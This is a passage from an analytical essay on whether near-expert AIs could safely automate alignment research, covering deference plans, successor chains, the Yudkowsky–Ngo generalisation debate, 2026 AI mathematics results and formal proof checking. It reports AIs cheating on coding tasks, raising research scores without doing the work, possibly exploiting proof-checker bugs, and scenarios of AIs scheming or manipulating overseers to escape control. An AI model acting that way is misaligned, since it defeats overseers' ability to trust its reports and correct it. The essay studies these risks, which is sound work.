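Greenblatt wants to align an AI that is only just able to take over the research. He agrees that people would struggle to align a wildly superhuman AI directly, but sees no reason why the same arguments should make it extremely hard to stop an AI about as capable as top experts from scheming. Weaker AIs, under supervision, would add a great deal of labour to that job. On this plan, developers prepare for AIs above the danger threshold while their AIs are still below it.

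Greenblatt also asks for less than what his opponents call alignment, which is an AI that would steer the future as humanity would on full reflection. He wants one that stays open to correction and reliably pursues its developers' aims while it runs safety research, even when nobody can check its work. His opponents reply that nobody knows how to put a specific goal into any AI, weak or strong. They accept that an AI can be weak enough to control but deny that weakness makes it any easier to align.

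Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Greenblatt and his colleague Stastny, sets out the plan in more detail. Deferring means letting AIs do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, deal with dangers from elsewhere, and make the strategic decisions. Greenblatt and Stastny would defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum required, because more capable AIs are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. They see little need for greater capability, since AIs no smarter than top experts might already run at more than thirty times human speed.

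They hope for what they call a "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first AIs, if aligned and wise enough, make their successors more so, and small faults shrink with each generation. In the earlier example, alignment had a 98 percent chance of surviving each step, so it was more likely than not to fail within 35 steps. If each generation instead halved the chance of failure, from 2 percent to 1 percent to half a percent and so on, alignment would have about a 96 percent chance of surviving indefinitely.

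Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but they don't know how hard it is to reach. They guess that AIs with a good start would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks if they had perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers. They say that deferring in a rush would be hugely risky and that more time would be much better. For most of the essay, they assume that somebody has already made sure the first AIs aren't scheming. Their opponents think that is much of what nobody can do, so the estimate will not persuade them.

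### A chain of successors

Josh Clymer, another AI safety researcher, answered Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025 with *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*. In his more demanding scenario, developers build AIs as trustworthy as the best people alive and ask them to solve the rest of the problem. These AIs would have to pass what he calls the "god emperor test", which means they would keep democratic institutions in charge even if given absolute power. Clymer thinks most people would fail it. He recalls a seemingly kind college friend who said he would, if given the chance, kill everyone and replace them with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

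His other scenario starts with an AI that people can trust only to follow instructions on machine learning projects that would take an expert a year. Developers ask it to build an AI that they can trust with two-year projects, then ask that AI for one they can trust in other fields, and so on. Each AI only has to align a successor slightly more capable than itself.

Clymer suggests two ways an AI limited to one-year projects could train another to do two-year projects. Many copies of the weaker AI could work together to grade the stronger one. Or the weaker AI could collect old forecasting questions whose outcomes it knows and the stronger AI doesn't, then mark answers it could not have worked out itself.

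Commenters accused Clymer of assuming what he needed to prove, since an AI that people can trust with a year of research is already a large part of the solution. One pointed out that Claude still cheated on programming tasks that take an hour. Clymer replied that people only have to align the first AI in the chain, which needn't do much more work than they can evaluate. That is a reasonable answer about the later AIs, but the commenters' objection was about the first one.

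Clymer leaves open whether the first link will hold. He thinks AIs might learn to scheme or might learn to follow instructions, and that the book's arguments fit any probability of takeover from 10 to 90 percent. A critic answered that not knowing the outcome doesn't make the possibilities equally likely. For example, the last digit of 139!, the product of every whole number from 1 to 139, must be 0 because one of those numbers is 10, but someone who hadn't worked this out might guess that all ten digits are equally likely. The comparison is a fair warning against treating ignorance as even odds, although nobody has a calculation that simple for alignment.

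### Many fast experts or one better mind

Clymer asks readers to imagine 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, running at ten times human speed. In three months they would do 25,000 years' worth of individual work, but each copy would have only two and a half years to think. If each discovery depends on the one before, the 25,000-year total greatly overstates how much the extra copies help. Clymer admits this could be a serious problem and suggests that the AIs might arrange a short pause. A one-year pause would give each copy ten years to think.

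Greenblatt's rough guess was that more than 100,000 AIs, each just able to take over safety research, would find a lasting solution if they had the equivalent of twenty years to work before much more capable AIs arrived. That is at least two million years of individual work. An opponent thought there was about a 70 percent chance that any amount of thinking sufficient to solve alignment would also be sufficient to defeat humanity, however many AIs shared it. If so, using many expert-level AIs instead of one superhuman AI does not lower the danger.

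Yudkowsky and Soares object that many copies of an expert would not be good enough to solve alignment, which they say takes an AI that exceeds humanity's geniuses. The copies may also all make the same mistake. Carlsmith, discussing how to check research, gives an example of the limits of numbers: a huge team of average online workers would be badly placed to judge a new piece of string theory, even if somebody divided the task into small parts. But Clymer and Greenblatt propose copies of top experts, so the example only partly applies to their proposal.

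The difference between quantity and quality can also be smaller than it looks. Carl Shulman, who commented on Ngo's write-up, noted that fewer errors per step could bring disproportionate gains in long chains of reasoning. A chain of 100 steps with a 1 percent chance of error at each has about a 37 percent chance of being right throughout. If the chance of error falls to 0.1 percent, that rises to about 90 percent. Copies that catch each other's mistakes might achieve this without any copy becoming cleverer. But for the same reason, a slightly more reliable model could suddenly become able to carry out a long and dangerous plan.

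Much depends on the kind of work that remains. A commenter who doubts that the window exists compares alignment to an excavation. Enough people with shovels will finish the job if there is only sand, but the commenter thinks there is probably bedrock underneath that no amount of human-level labour will get through.

### How much faster, and at what?

Suppose AI takes over a share p of the work in a research project and does it instantly. People still have to do the rest, so the project takes 1 − p of the time it took before, and the speed-up is at most 1/(1 − p). If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. At 90 percent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. If AI does 90 percent of the work but only ten times as fast as people would, the project goes about five times as fast.

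In the discussion of Redwood's essay, one participant estimated that AIs that could do week-long machine learning tasks, but had no interesting ideas, might speed up safety work five to ten times if they were cheap and fast enough. By the formula, this requires 80 to 90 percent of safety research time to go into work that needs no interesting ideas. That share could be right, since Transformer reports that current models, given a description and some supervision, can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results.

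But p depends on how hard the problem is as well as on what the AI can do. Suppose solving alignment takes nine years of coding and experiments and one year of finding the right ideas. An AI that does all the coding and experiments cuts the project from ten years to one. If finding the ideas takes fifty years instead, the same AI cuts the project from 59 years to 50, a speed-up of less than 1.2 times. So two people who agree about everything the AI can do may still disagree about whether it would help enormously or only slightly, because one thinks alignment mostly needs experiments and the other thinks it needs a new science of minds, whose ideas people would still have to find.

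The formula also assumes that people keep working as they did before. If experiments take almost no effort, researchers can test a hundred half-formed ideas instead of arguing about which one deserves a month's work, and their thinking may go faster too. Carlsmith's hope that automated experimenters will help with conceptual work rests partly on this effect. It helps less with ideas that no experiment can test, which Yudkowsky's side considers the most important.

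AI also speeds up capabilities research, and the relative speed of alignment and capabilities research matters as much as the speed of either. If AI can do 90 percent of capabilities research but only half of alignment research, capabilities advance ten times as fast and alignment twice as fast. Researchers then make only a fifth as much progress on alignment for each step in capability. Even if Christiano is right that AIs able to double the pace of AI research can greatly accelerate alignment research, alignment could still fall behind.

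### Teaching AIs the missing skills first

If alignment research needs skills that AIs acquire late, developers could try to teach those skills early. Greenblatt and Stastny propose making AIs capable of fully automating safety work sooner, relative to when they acquire more dangerous abilities. They want AIs to be better at solving messy conceptual problems, foreseeing safety issues and making decisions when feedback is poor or absent. Others are trying to improve how language models reason about questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as those in philosophy. Another suggestion is to make AIs better strategists, in the hope that they will see the danger of rapid self-improvement and help people arrange a pause. Its proposer warns that misaligned AIs could use the same skill to take over.

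Critics reply that the same weaknesses hold back capabilities research. An AI with better judgement about vague problems would also be better at designing its successor. Skills are also hard to keep separate. Telling a model to "think step by step" began as a seemingly harmless way to get better answers, then inspired new training methods and helped lead to today's reasoning models. Faster progress would also leave less time for people negotiating a pause or developing ways to verify one. One critic argues that more capable models may acquire the skills anyway, and expects that developers won't hand over research because they won't know whether to trust the models. This critic would therefore rather work on alignment directly.

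Greenblatt and Stastny acknowledge that some general acceleration might be unavoidable. Suppose AIs would otherwise become dangerous in 24 months and able to do the safety research in 30, and special training brought those dates forward to 22 and 20 months. AIs could then do safety research for two months before becoming dangerous, but people would have two months less to prepare. Someone who expects governments to agree on a pause if they have enough time should refuse that trade, while someone who expects no pause might accept it if two months of AI research is worth more than the two months people lost.

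## Whether skill in one field brings dangerous skill in others

Teaching AIs safety research before they become dangerous works only if developers can teach that skill without also teaching dangerous ones. Yudkowsky thinks any method good enough for a very hard task will carry over to tasks nobody wanted the AI to do. Ngo thinks an AI's abilities depend much more on what its developers train it for. The results of 2026 bear on this factual disagreement.

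### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky's usual example is a self-driving system that has practised only in red cars. Training adjusts the system until it judges distances and brakes in time, and those abilities work just as well in a blue car. Point 8 of *AGI Ruin* makes the general claim that the best algorithms for the problems people want solved, which are also the easiest for training to find, readily extend to problems people would rather an AI not solve. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that developers might manage to build a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to, but not one that drives red cars very well and is unable to drive blue ones. A refusal depends on the AI's aims, so it doesn't provide passive safety.

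Developers might respond by using a system that is good only at what it has practised. Yudkowsky answers this in point 11. Practice works when attempts are quick, as when a chess program plays an enormous number of games against itself. But if each attempt to build a microscopic factory took a day, a million attempts in a row would take more than 2,700 years. An AI that can do such a task must therefore succeed at something far from anything it has practised, and Yudkowsky thinks such an AI is general enough to be dangerous.

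Yudkowsky draws his evidence from brains and language models. The human brain has a region for vision but none for designing cars, yet people design them. In a 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to need separate training in many fields. GPT-3 later turned out to be simpler in design and more general than even Yudkowsky had argued such systems would be.

The car example makes his conclusion look better supported than it is, because paint has nothing to do with steering. Learning Spanish helps a person learn Portuguese but does little for their swimming. Proving theorems and seizing power might be as closely related as Spanish and Portuguese or hardly related at all, and the car example can't show which.

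### What the skills might have in common

According to Yudkowsky, hard tasks have consequentialist reasoning in common, which means searching for actions that bring about a chosen result and finding ways around obstacles. The system looks for an action a that makes S(f(a)) as large as possible, where f(a) is the action's outcome and S scores that outcome. In chess, f follows from the rules and S is highest for a win. For a company planning a product, f depends on customers and suppliers, and S might be profit.

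On this account, a search that is good at raising one score can raise another, just as a route planner that can find a hospital can also find a bank. Such a search could do harm without malice. Yudkowsky asks people to imagine a broken time machine that has no mind and produces whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. If killing its operators leads to more paperclips, its outputs will kill them.

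The search can be hard to see. Ngo pointed out that a cat's visual cortex seems only to recognise patterns. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that no animal is only a visual cortex. When a cat misses a mouse, small changes may occur all over its brain. The changed parts later work together to catch mice, though someone who examined each part separately might find nothing that looked like a search. People also search deliberately through imagined plans, which he thinks is partly why they have spaceships and cats don't.

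Ngo suggested a planner that considers only hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that it might be less dangerous, but argued that if somebody gave it a description of the real world as its next hypothetical, it would produce dangerous plans without any change to its internal workings.

The formula also shows a limit to his argument. Swapping in a new S may be easy, but a good f takes knowledge. A route planner that has only a map of Paris is no use in Tokyo. A theorem-prover can work with an f that contains only the rules of logic, but an AI trying to seize power has to predict how people, banks and computer networks will respond. So how far an AI's skill carries over depends partly on how much it has learned about the world.

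### Why training might not produce a power-seeker

Ngo accepted that consequentialist reasoning is valuable in a complicated world. But he doubted that training an AI to do science would produce as much of it as evolution did, because he thought science rewards power-seeking less than survival did. He said chief executives need long-term memory, motivation and the ability to stay coherent for months, whereas mathematics seemed to him much closer to pattern recognition. Yudkowsky replied that human mathematics is full of goals, because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones.

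Ngo also thought an AI was unlikely to develop a model of itself by accident. Nearly every organism has something like one, but evolution selected heavily for it. Yudkowsky was more worried about how close an AI might be to having such a model, since training could produce one by chance if having one helped even slightly with the assigned task.

They also disagreed over what to learn from chimpanzees. Human brains are very similar to chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build rockets, which might suggest that a small change in design can produce a general ability. Ngo argued that the similarity makes a major change in the underlying algorithm unlikely. He said chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence, but evolution never directed it at technology, largely because they lacked a culture in which inventions could accumulate. AIs learn from human culture from the start, so he did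 not expect it to give them the same sudden gain.

If Ngo is right, general intelligence alone does less for an animal or an AI than Yudkowsky thinks. But Beth Barnes, an AI researcher who commented on Ngo's draft, thought that predicting the world and influencing it might have much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science do. Yudkowsky said he had more detailed reasons for his view, but he would not list the abilities that current designs lacked, because a correct list could help people build AGI. That precaution is sensible if he is right, but it leaves others unable to check his reasons.

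Ngo pointed out that Yudkowsky had concentrated on AIs that improve themselves, but deep learning had since produced powerful systems by using large amounts of computing power instead. He thought a similar surprise might make consequentialist reasoning less important than it looked. Yudkowsky accepted that the future is hard to predict, but he compared counting on one particular helpful surprise to expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matches. The surprise Ngo cited had also brought powerful AI sooner, which made it an uncomfortable precedent.

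### The 2021 exchange about theorems

To make the disagreement concrete, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's theory ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said it did not. He suggested the ABC conjecture as the theorem for his story about the aliens. The conjecture concerns the prime factors of three whole numbers when two of them add up to the third. One mathematician says he has proved it, but many others do not accept the proof. The shallow prover Yudkowsky had in mind would learn proof patterns by practising against itself, and a separate search program would choose which to try, as in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go.

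Yudkowsky thought it plausibly much easier to build a superhuman theorem-prover without agency than a superhuman scientist without it, though he wasn't certain this would work. He objected that no pivotal act consists only of proofs, but he did not predict that great mathematics would require a dangerous AI. Ngo had in mind a more capable system that understood mathematics more deeply than humans do but perhaps nothing else.

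Yudkowsky also expected AIs descended from the methods of the time to generalise to taking over the world if they became superhuman enough at almost anything. He thought this would plausibly happen more slowly, and at a higher level of skill, with theorem-proving. He worried much more about profitable skills and any he could think of that would save the world. Later that month he said he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended.

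The two men compared theorem-proving with kinds of work that involve more and more contact with the world. The table shows what they discussed beside what AI had done by December 2026.

| Work | What makes it more dangerous, according to Yudkowsky | AI results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Little, if a computer checks the proof and the AI needs no knowledge of the world | Proofs of several of the most famous open problems |
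| Analysing data the AI did not collect | It forms hypotheses about the real world | A search of DNA databases that found an enzyme system |
| Designing experiments | It chooses actions for their effects | Experiments in AI research |
| Doing alignment research | It thinks about AI code and human psychology | Assistance to human researchers |

Ngo did not think there were sharp breaks between these kinds of work. He said that some physics is hardly distinguishable from mathematics, and that an AI that reads a file of collider results is in a very different position from one that controls a body.

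### The proofs of 2026

AI progressed very quickly in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had shown that the equations for smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down in a finite time. Mathematicians had been unable to determine whether this could happen for about ninety years.

Willison's blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of how its internal model solved the problem. The company tried the model on every open Millennium problem, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The agents had a solution about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* that about 10,000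 agents worked in parallel.

On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 more problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 percent. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the others were proofs of general statements.

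These results needed far less computing than the September proof. On average, they took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent.

One of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles with many rules. Each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture states, roughly, that no efficient method can always tell a puzzle in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from one in which hardly any can, unless efficient methods exist for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, as a result, finding even a slightly better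 approximation than a standard technique gives is, for many optimisation problems, as hard as solving the hardest problems in that class exactly. A day after the release, he wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs.

Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean.

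In November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement by Alpöge, the mathematician who worked on the proof with Claude. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting and guided Claude to a similar situation in the full problem, after which Claude went far beyond him.

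Alpöge's example of Claude's contribution is a step that replaces a tool from an older proof of an analogous statement about a different kind of number system. The older proof relies on functions that equal zero many times over at the same point, which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. The new argument uses a chain of operations, called theta lifts, that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, so a sum up to a million would take a chain of a thousand. Alpöge thought this would astonish other mathematicians. Many of them would probably count it as an original idea, which makes it harder to describe Claude as only recalling known proofs.

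### The enzyme search

In September, Anthropic announced an example of the second kind of work. It said about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which bacteria use against viruses and scientists use to edit genes. The agents used sequences other people had collected, but they had to recognise something of biological interest, which takes more than following the rules of logic. As of early October, nobody knew what the system did.

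A dispute over who made the discovery first complicates the evidence. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them.

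If Mestre is right about the guidance, the search is weaker evidence of what Claude can discover alone, though the 950 agents may still have done work that would have taken people a long time. The Navier–Stokes proof led to a similar argument. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been working on related problems, partly with OpenAI's coding tool. According to Willison, Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. These disputes make it harder to know how much of the thinking came from the AI, though they don't affect whether the proof is correct.

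### Narrow provers and general models

DeepMind's AlphaProof was a modest real counterpart to the system Yudkowsky imagined in 2021. It combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and wrote its proofs in Lean. In 2024, it and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. But the major results of 2026 came from other kinds of system.

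Claude, which worked on both the Riemann hypothesis and the enzyme search, is a general model that also writes software and answers questions about almost anything. GPT-6 Astra, which put the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, is also general, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that it could break into a simulated company network. Less is public about the internal model behind the October results. OpenAI calls it a frontier model, is working to release it, and wants to keep evaluating such models on mathematics and other sciences, but did not explain in its announcement how it trained the model.

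Some indirect evidence suggests that the internal model is also general. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) describes routinely testing new models on open research problems during development. One such test produced the company's disproof of a well-known geometry conjecture in May. This suggests that mathematical ability came with broader improvement, although OpenAI may also have given the model a great deal of extra training in mathematics.

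Yudkowsky had worried about AIs whose owners could make them more powerful by running them for longer. GPT-3 did not work that way, but today's models do. OpenAI could assign one agent to a problem for a few hours, or 10,000 agents for several days. This matters for D because an AI that is safe at one scale may not be safe at a much larger one.

AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein shapes, shows that an AI can be extremely valuable and still narrow. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, yet AlphaFold cannot write an email or break into a server. But conditions were ideal for a narrow system, because its developers could train it on well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out in the laboratory over decades. This fits point 11 of *AGI Ruin*, which allows that narrow systems work where they can get plenty of practice. Alignment research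 has no comparable database of correct answers to train a narrow system on.

### How much the results favour either side

The proofs are weaker evidence for Ngo's view over Yudkowsky's than their fame suggests, because neither man had ruled them out. If, for illustration, Ngo's view implied a 95 percent chance of great AI mathematics arriving before any catastrophe and Yudkowsky's implied 70 percent, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now be about 58 percent confident in Ngo's. The proofs would be much stronger evidence against the claim that original mathematics requires a mind that seeks power.

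The Riemann proof alarmed Yudkowsky. In the post Mowshowitz quotes, he says a proof of the hypothesis was the result people had most often named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Because people named it in advance, it can't be explained as AI merely solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. He thinks the same methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. That uranium is not yet weapons-grade, but the same process may get it there.

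This is consistent with his calm about the hypothesis in 2021, because he is worried about the methods rather than the theorem. Still, the comparison with uranium assumes a good deal. Engineers know how to get from 15 percent enriched uranium to weapons-grade material, and they know that most of the work is already done. Nobody has calculated how far proving theorems is from overpowering people. Yudkowsky's better point may be that a dangerous ability could surprise forecasters, as the proof did. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the site Metaculus still expected a proof in 2035.

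Williams offers the opposite reading, that the intelligence that solved the Riemann hypothesis may not reach far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, and that AI may still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. He also cites an example from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. Claude helped prove it without doing anything like that. But Bostrom was illustrating what a superintelligence might do if the proof were its only goal, so Claude's behavior barely tests his argument.

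The same models are good at mathematics and at breaking into computers, which seems to support Yudkowsky. Skill may have carried over from one to the other, or companies may have taught both, since they train their models heavily on software, and anyone who learns to repair code learns a lot about how it fails. The two activities are also unusually similar, because both involve long chains of exact reasoning and a quick way to find out whether an attempt worked. Skill might therefore carry over between them, as it does between driving red and blue cars in Yudkowsky's example, without carrying over to persuasion or military strategy.

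For people deciding whether an AI is safe to run, though, it makes no difference how it learned to break into computers. Yudkowsky told Ngo that much of his concern was about what happens first, not what is possible in principle. The record since 2021 favours him on that question. AlphaProof showed that narrow provers were possible, but the companies with the most computing power built general models, which they can sell to far more customers. Ngo may be right that a brilliant and harmless AI scientist could exist, but perhaps nobody will build one in time.

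### What would settle it

A company could measure the carry-over directly by making two copies of a partly trained model, training one at length on theorem-proving, and training the other on ordinary text with the same computing power. It would then test both on breaking into computers, persuasion, and long projects that involve other people. Yudkowsky's account would gain a lot of support if the copy trained on theorem-proving did much better than the other on all three, as would Ngo's if that copy improved only at tasks that resemble proofs.

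The test would have to use a very capable model. Yudkowsky expected theorem-proving to become dangerous only at a high level, so he could reasonably dismiss a negative result from a weak model. The company should also check how much extra training each copy needs before it becomes good at a dangerous task. A model that cannot yet break into a computer but learns to after ten examples is close, in Yudkowsky's sense, to a dangerous one, and a test of its present abilities would miss this.

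Without such an experiment, people can still watch how uneven AI's abilities remain. If models learn to solve much harder mathematical problems but stay poor at running a business or winning over a hostile committee, that would be the pattern Ngo predicted. If those abilities improved in step with mathematics, the result would be harder to interpret, because companies have good reason to train models for them separately.

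The most important question for the window is how close the skills of a good alignment researcher are to those of an AI that could escape control, and neither test would quite answer it. Mathematics is a poor substitute for alignment research in this comparison, because a prover can succeed without knowing that it is an AI or that people are supervising it, while an alignment researcher has to know how developers train and test AIs, and how those tests fail.

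## Whether people can check work they could not have done

An AI with dangerous skills might still be safe to use if it could only hand over plans, proofs and papers, and people acted only on what they had checked. Its aims would matter much less, because people would reject bad plans. Good checking would raise D, perhaps far enough to open a window. But the AI is useful only if it produces work that people couldn't have done themselves, and it isn't obvious that they can check such work.

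### Why Yudkowsky thinks they can't

Yudkowsky argues in points 28 to 30 of *AGI Ruin* that people can't check an AI's work if they could not have done it themselves. An AI that is smarter than people in some field considers options that they don't, so they can't foresee everything it might propose. They also can't tell from reading a proposal whether its results will be good, because it would take effect in a world they only partly understand.

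In point 30, Yudkowsky applies this to pivotal acts. If people can't already carry out such an act, he argues, the AI must know something they don't, at least that a certain series of actions leads to the result they want. They therefore can't rely on their own knowledge to work out what else those actions will do. He concludes that an AI can't produce anything decisive that people could check first and then use safely. If people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, the AI is much weaker than they are in that field, because they couldn't be so sure about a plan from an equally intelligent human who was trying to fool them.

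He illustrates the problem with an air conditioner. Even if people in the thirteenth century saw the design, they wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they didn't know. He thinks people today have a similarly poor understanding of the human mind, so an AI's strategy for manipulating them might work even if they saw it in advance.

The example also suggests a way to check things one doesn't understand. The thirteenth-century owners could switch the machine on in a shed and feel the air. They would learn that it cools, but not what else it does. Engineers began putting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators around 1930 because they seemed harmless. A test in a shed would not have shown that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which chemists worked out only in the 1970s.

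Yudkowsky sets a strict standard when he asks whether people can understand all of a plan's effects. Nobody knows all the effects of a new bridge, but engineers can be confident that it won't collapse. He also doesn't distinguish between two reasons why people might fail to find a plan. They may lack a fact about the world, as the owners of the air conditioner did, or they may know all the relevant facts but have too many possibilities to search. Trying all million combinations of a six-dial padlock at one per second takes about eleven and a half days, but checking a suggested combination takes a second. So Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger for plans that depend on unknown facts than for plans that are merely hard to find.

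### Systems that only answer or advise

Some proposals limit the AI's output, in the extreme case to yes-or-no answers. Even these give it some influence, since thirty answers let it choose among about a billion combinations, and a page of prose gives it far more. Yudkowsky suspects that an AI much smarter than people could escape their control if they merely looked at its output.

Yudkowsky told Shah in November 2021 that a system that writes plans but cannot carry them out is no significant improvement over one that can, if the plans are meant to be powerful enough, in human hands, to save the world. He asked people to picture the actual plan. For nanotechnology, it might be megabytes of instructions for where tiny manipulators should put trillions of atoms, and nobody could check what all of them were for.

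As Shah pointed out, a lethal plan would have to fool the people carrying it out. That makes the AI's job harder, because the plan must both kill people and look harmless to them. But if an honest plan would also be megabytes of instructions that people can't understand, the AI doesn't need to disguise a lethal one, because people could hardly tell the two apart.

People could refuse to carry out any plan they don't understand, which would restore Shah's protection but rule out some of the most powerful plans. So a plan-only system raises D for work that people can understand step by step. For other work, they must either give up the benefit or trust the AI.

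### How much easier checking is

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (disagreement 19), Christiano calls Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't verify work they could not have done "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He writes that it doesn't match experience in research and development, where verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He thinks people might be able to verify contributions to alignment research too.

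The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem partly supports Christiano. Andrew Wiles worked on it for about seven years before presenting it in June 1993. Anthropic recounts that two months into an intensive effort to verify the proof, a reviewer asked a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed about a year to repair it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor. As Christiano would expect, checking the proof took much less time than producing it. But several of the world's best mathematicians still needed two months to find the mistake, even though it was an honest one and Wiles wanted them to find it.

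In research and development, the people who do the work usually want the project to succeed, and customers find out when a product doesn't work. Christiano himself doubts that alignment failures will be exposed so readily. He writes that companies can probably sell valuable AI without solving alignment, so nothing will "force" them to solve it until it's too late. He still thinks researchers can learn a lot beforehand from small models of alignment failures and from theoretical questions they can't yet answer.

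Even honest work can arrive faster than people can check it. If checking work takes a tenth as long as doing it, people who only check can keep up with ten times as much work as they could have done themselves. For the thirtyfold speed-up that Barnett and Gillen have in mind, checking would have to take a thirtieth as long as doing the work, unless machines did some of the checking.

### Four ways to check

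How easily people can check a piece of work depends less on how clever it is than on what kind of check it allows.

| Check | Example | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A theorem that a computer verifies step by step | A correct proof of the wrong statement |
| Measured score | The speed of a program on a fixed set of tasks | A trick that raises the score without doing the job |
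| Physical test | A trial of a new drug | Harm that comes later, or only when many people use it |
| Expert judgement | A theory of why an AI's aims will stay the same as it learns | A mistake the experts share, or an argument designed to persuade them |

A score is easy to read, but it measures only what its designer thought of, and AI systems doing research have already found ways to raise their scores without doing the work. Physical tests can reveal effects that nobody predicted, but people must survive the test, and its conditions must resemble those in which they will use the result. A test of a method for aligning superintelligence meets both requirements only if somebody can run it on a weaker system that fails in the same way as a superintelligence would.

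Expert judgement is the weakest check on a deceptive author, because a false argument passes if it convinces the experts. An AI that has read everything a reviewer has published may know which arguments that reviewer finds convincing, but this knowledge would not help it get a false proof past a computer proof checker.

### What a proof checker guarantees

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, because there are too many steps for people. In Lean, every proof has to pass through the kernel, a small program that accepts a step only if the rules allow it.

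If a proof checker accepts a proof, the author's honesty makes no difference to whether the theorem is true. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Nobody has to understand the proof, either. Madhavapeddy (2026) writes in *Was software just always too complex for humans?* that the Lean community had certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis although no human yet understood how it worked.

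This refutes the broad claim that people can't check work they couldn't have done. It doesn't refute point 30, which is about acts that change the world, but it shows that an author far ahead of its readers in a field can still be unable to pass off a false result as true.

A proof that Lean accepts may not prove the theorem people wanted. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If the Lean version mistakenly required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, the statement would be true but worthless, because no such number exists. Lean would accept a one- or two-line proof of it.

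Some real gaps of this kind are less obvious. About 45 percent of the papers in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, according to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to a passage from the same post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 theorems had such code. For around 38 of them, roughly one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that a computer had checked the main result.

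The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore checked four things before they certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the exported proof. The export contained no executable code, so nothing malicious in the original files could interfere with the checkers.

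They used several checkers because a checker can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that by 2026 AI had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people began to worry that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof it had been asked for. Breitner had not seen an AI try this unless somebody told it to. He wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it never accepts a false theorem. People still have to trust set theory and the computer, but both are much easier to trust than an AI with unknown aims.

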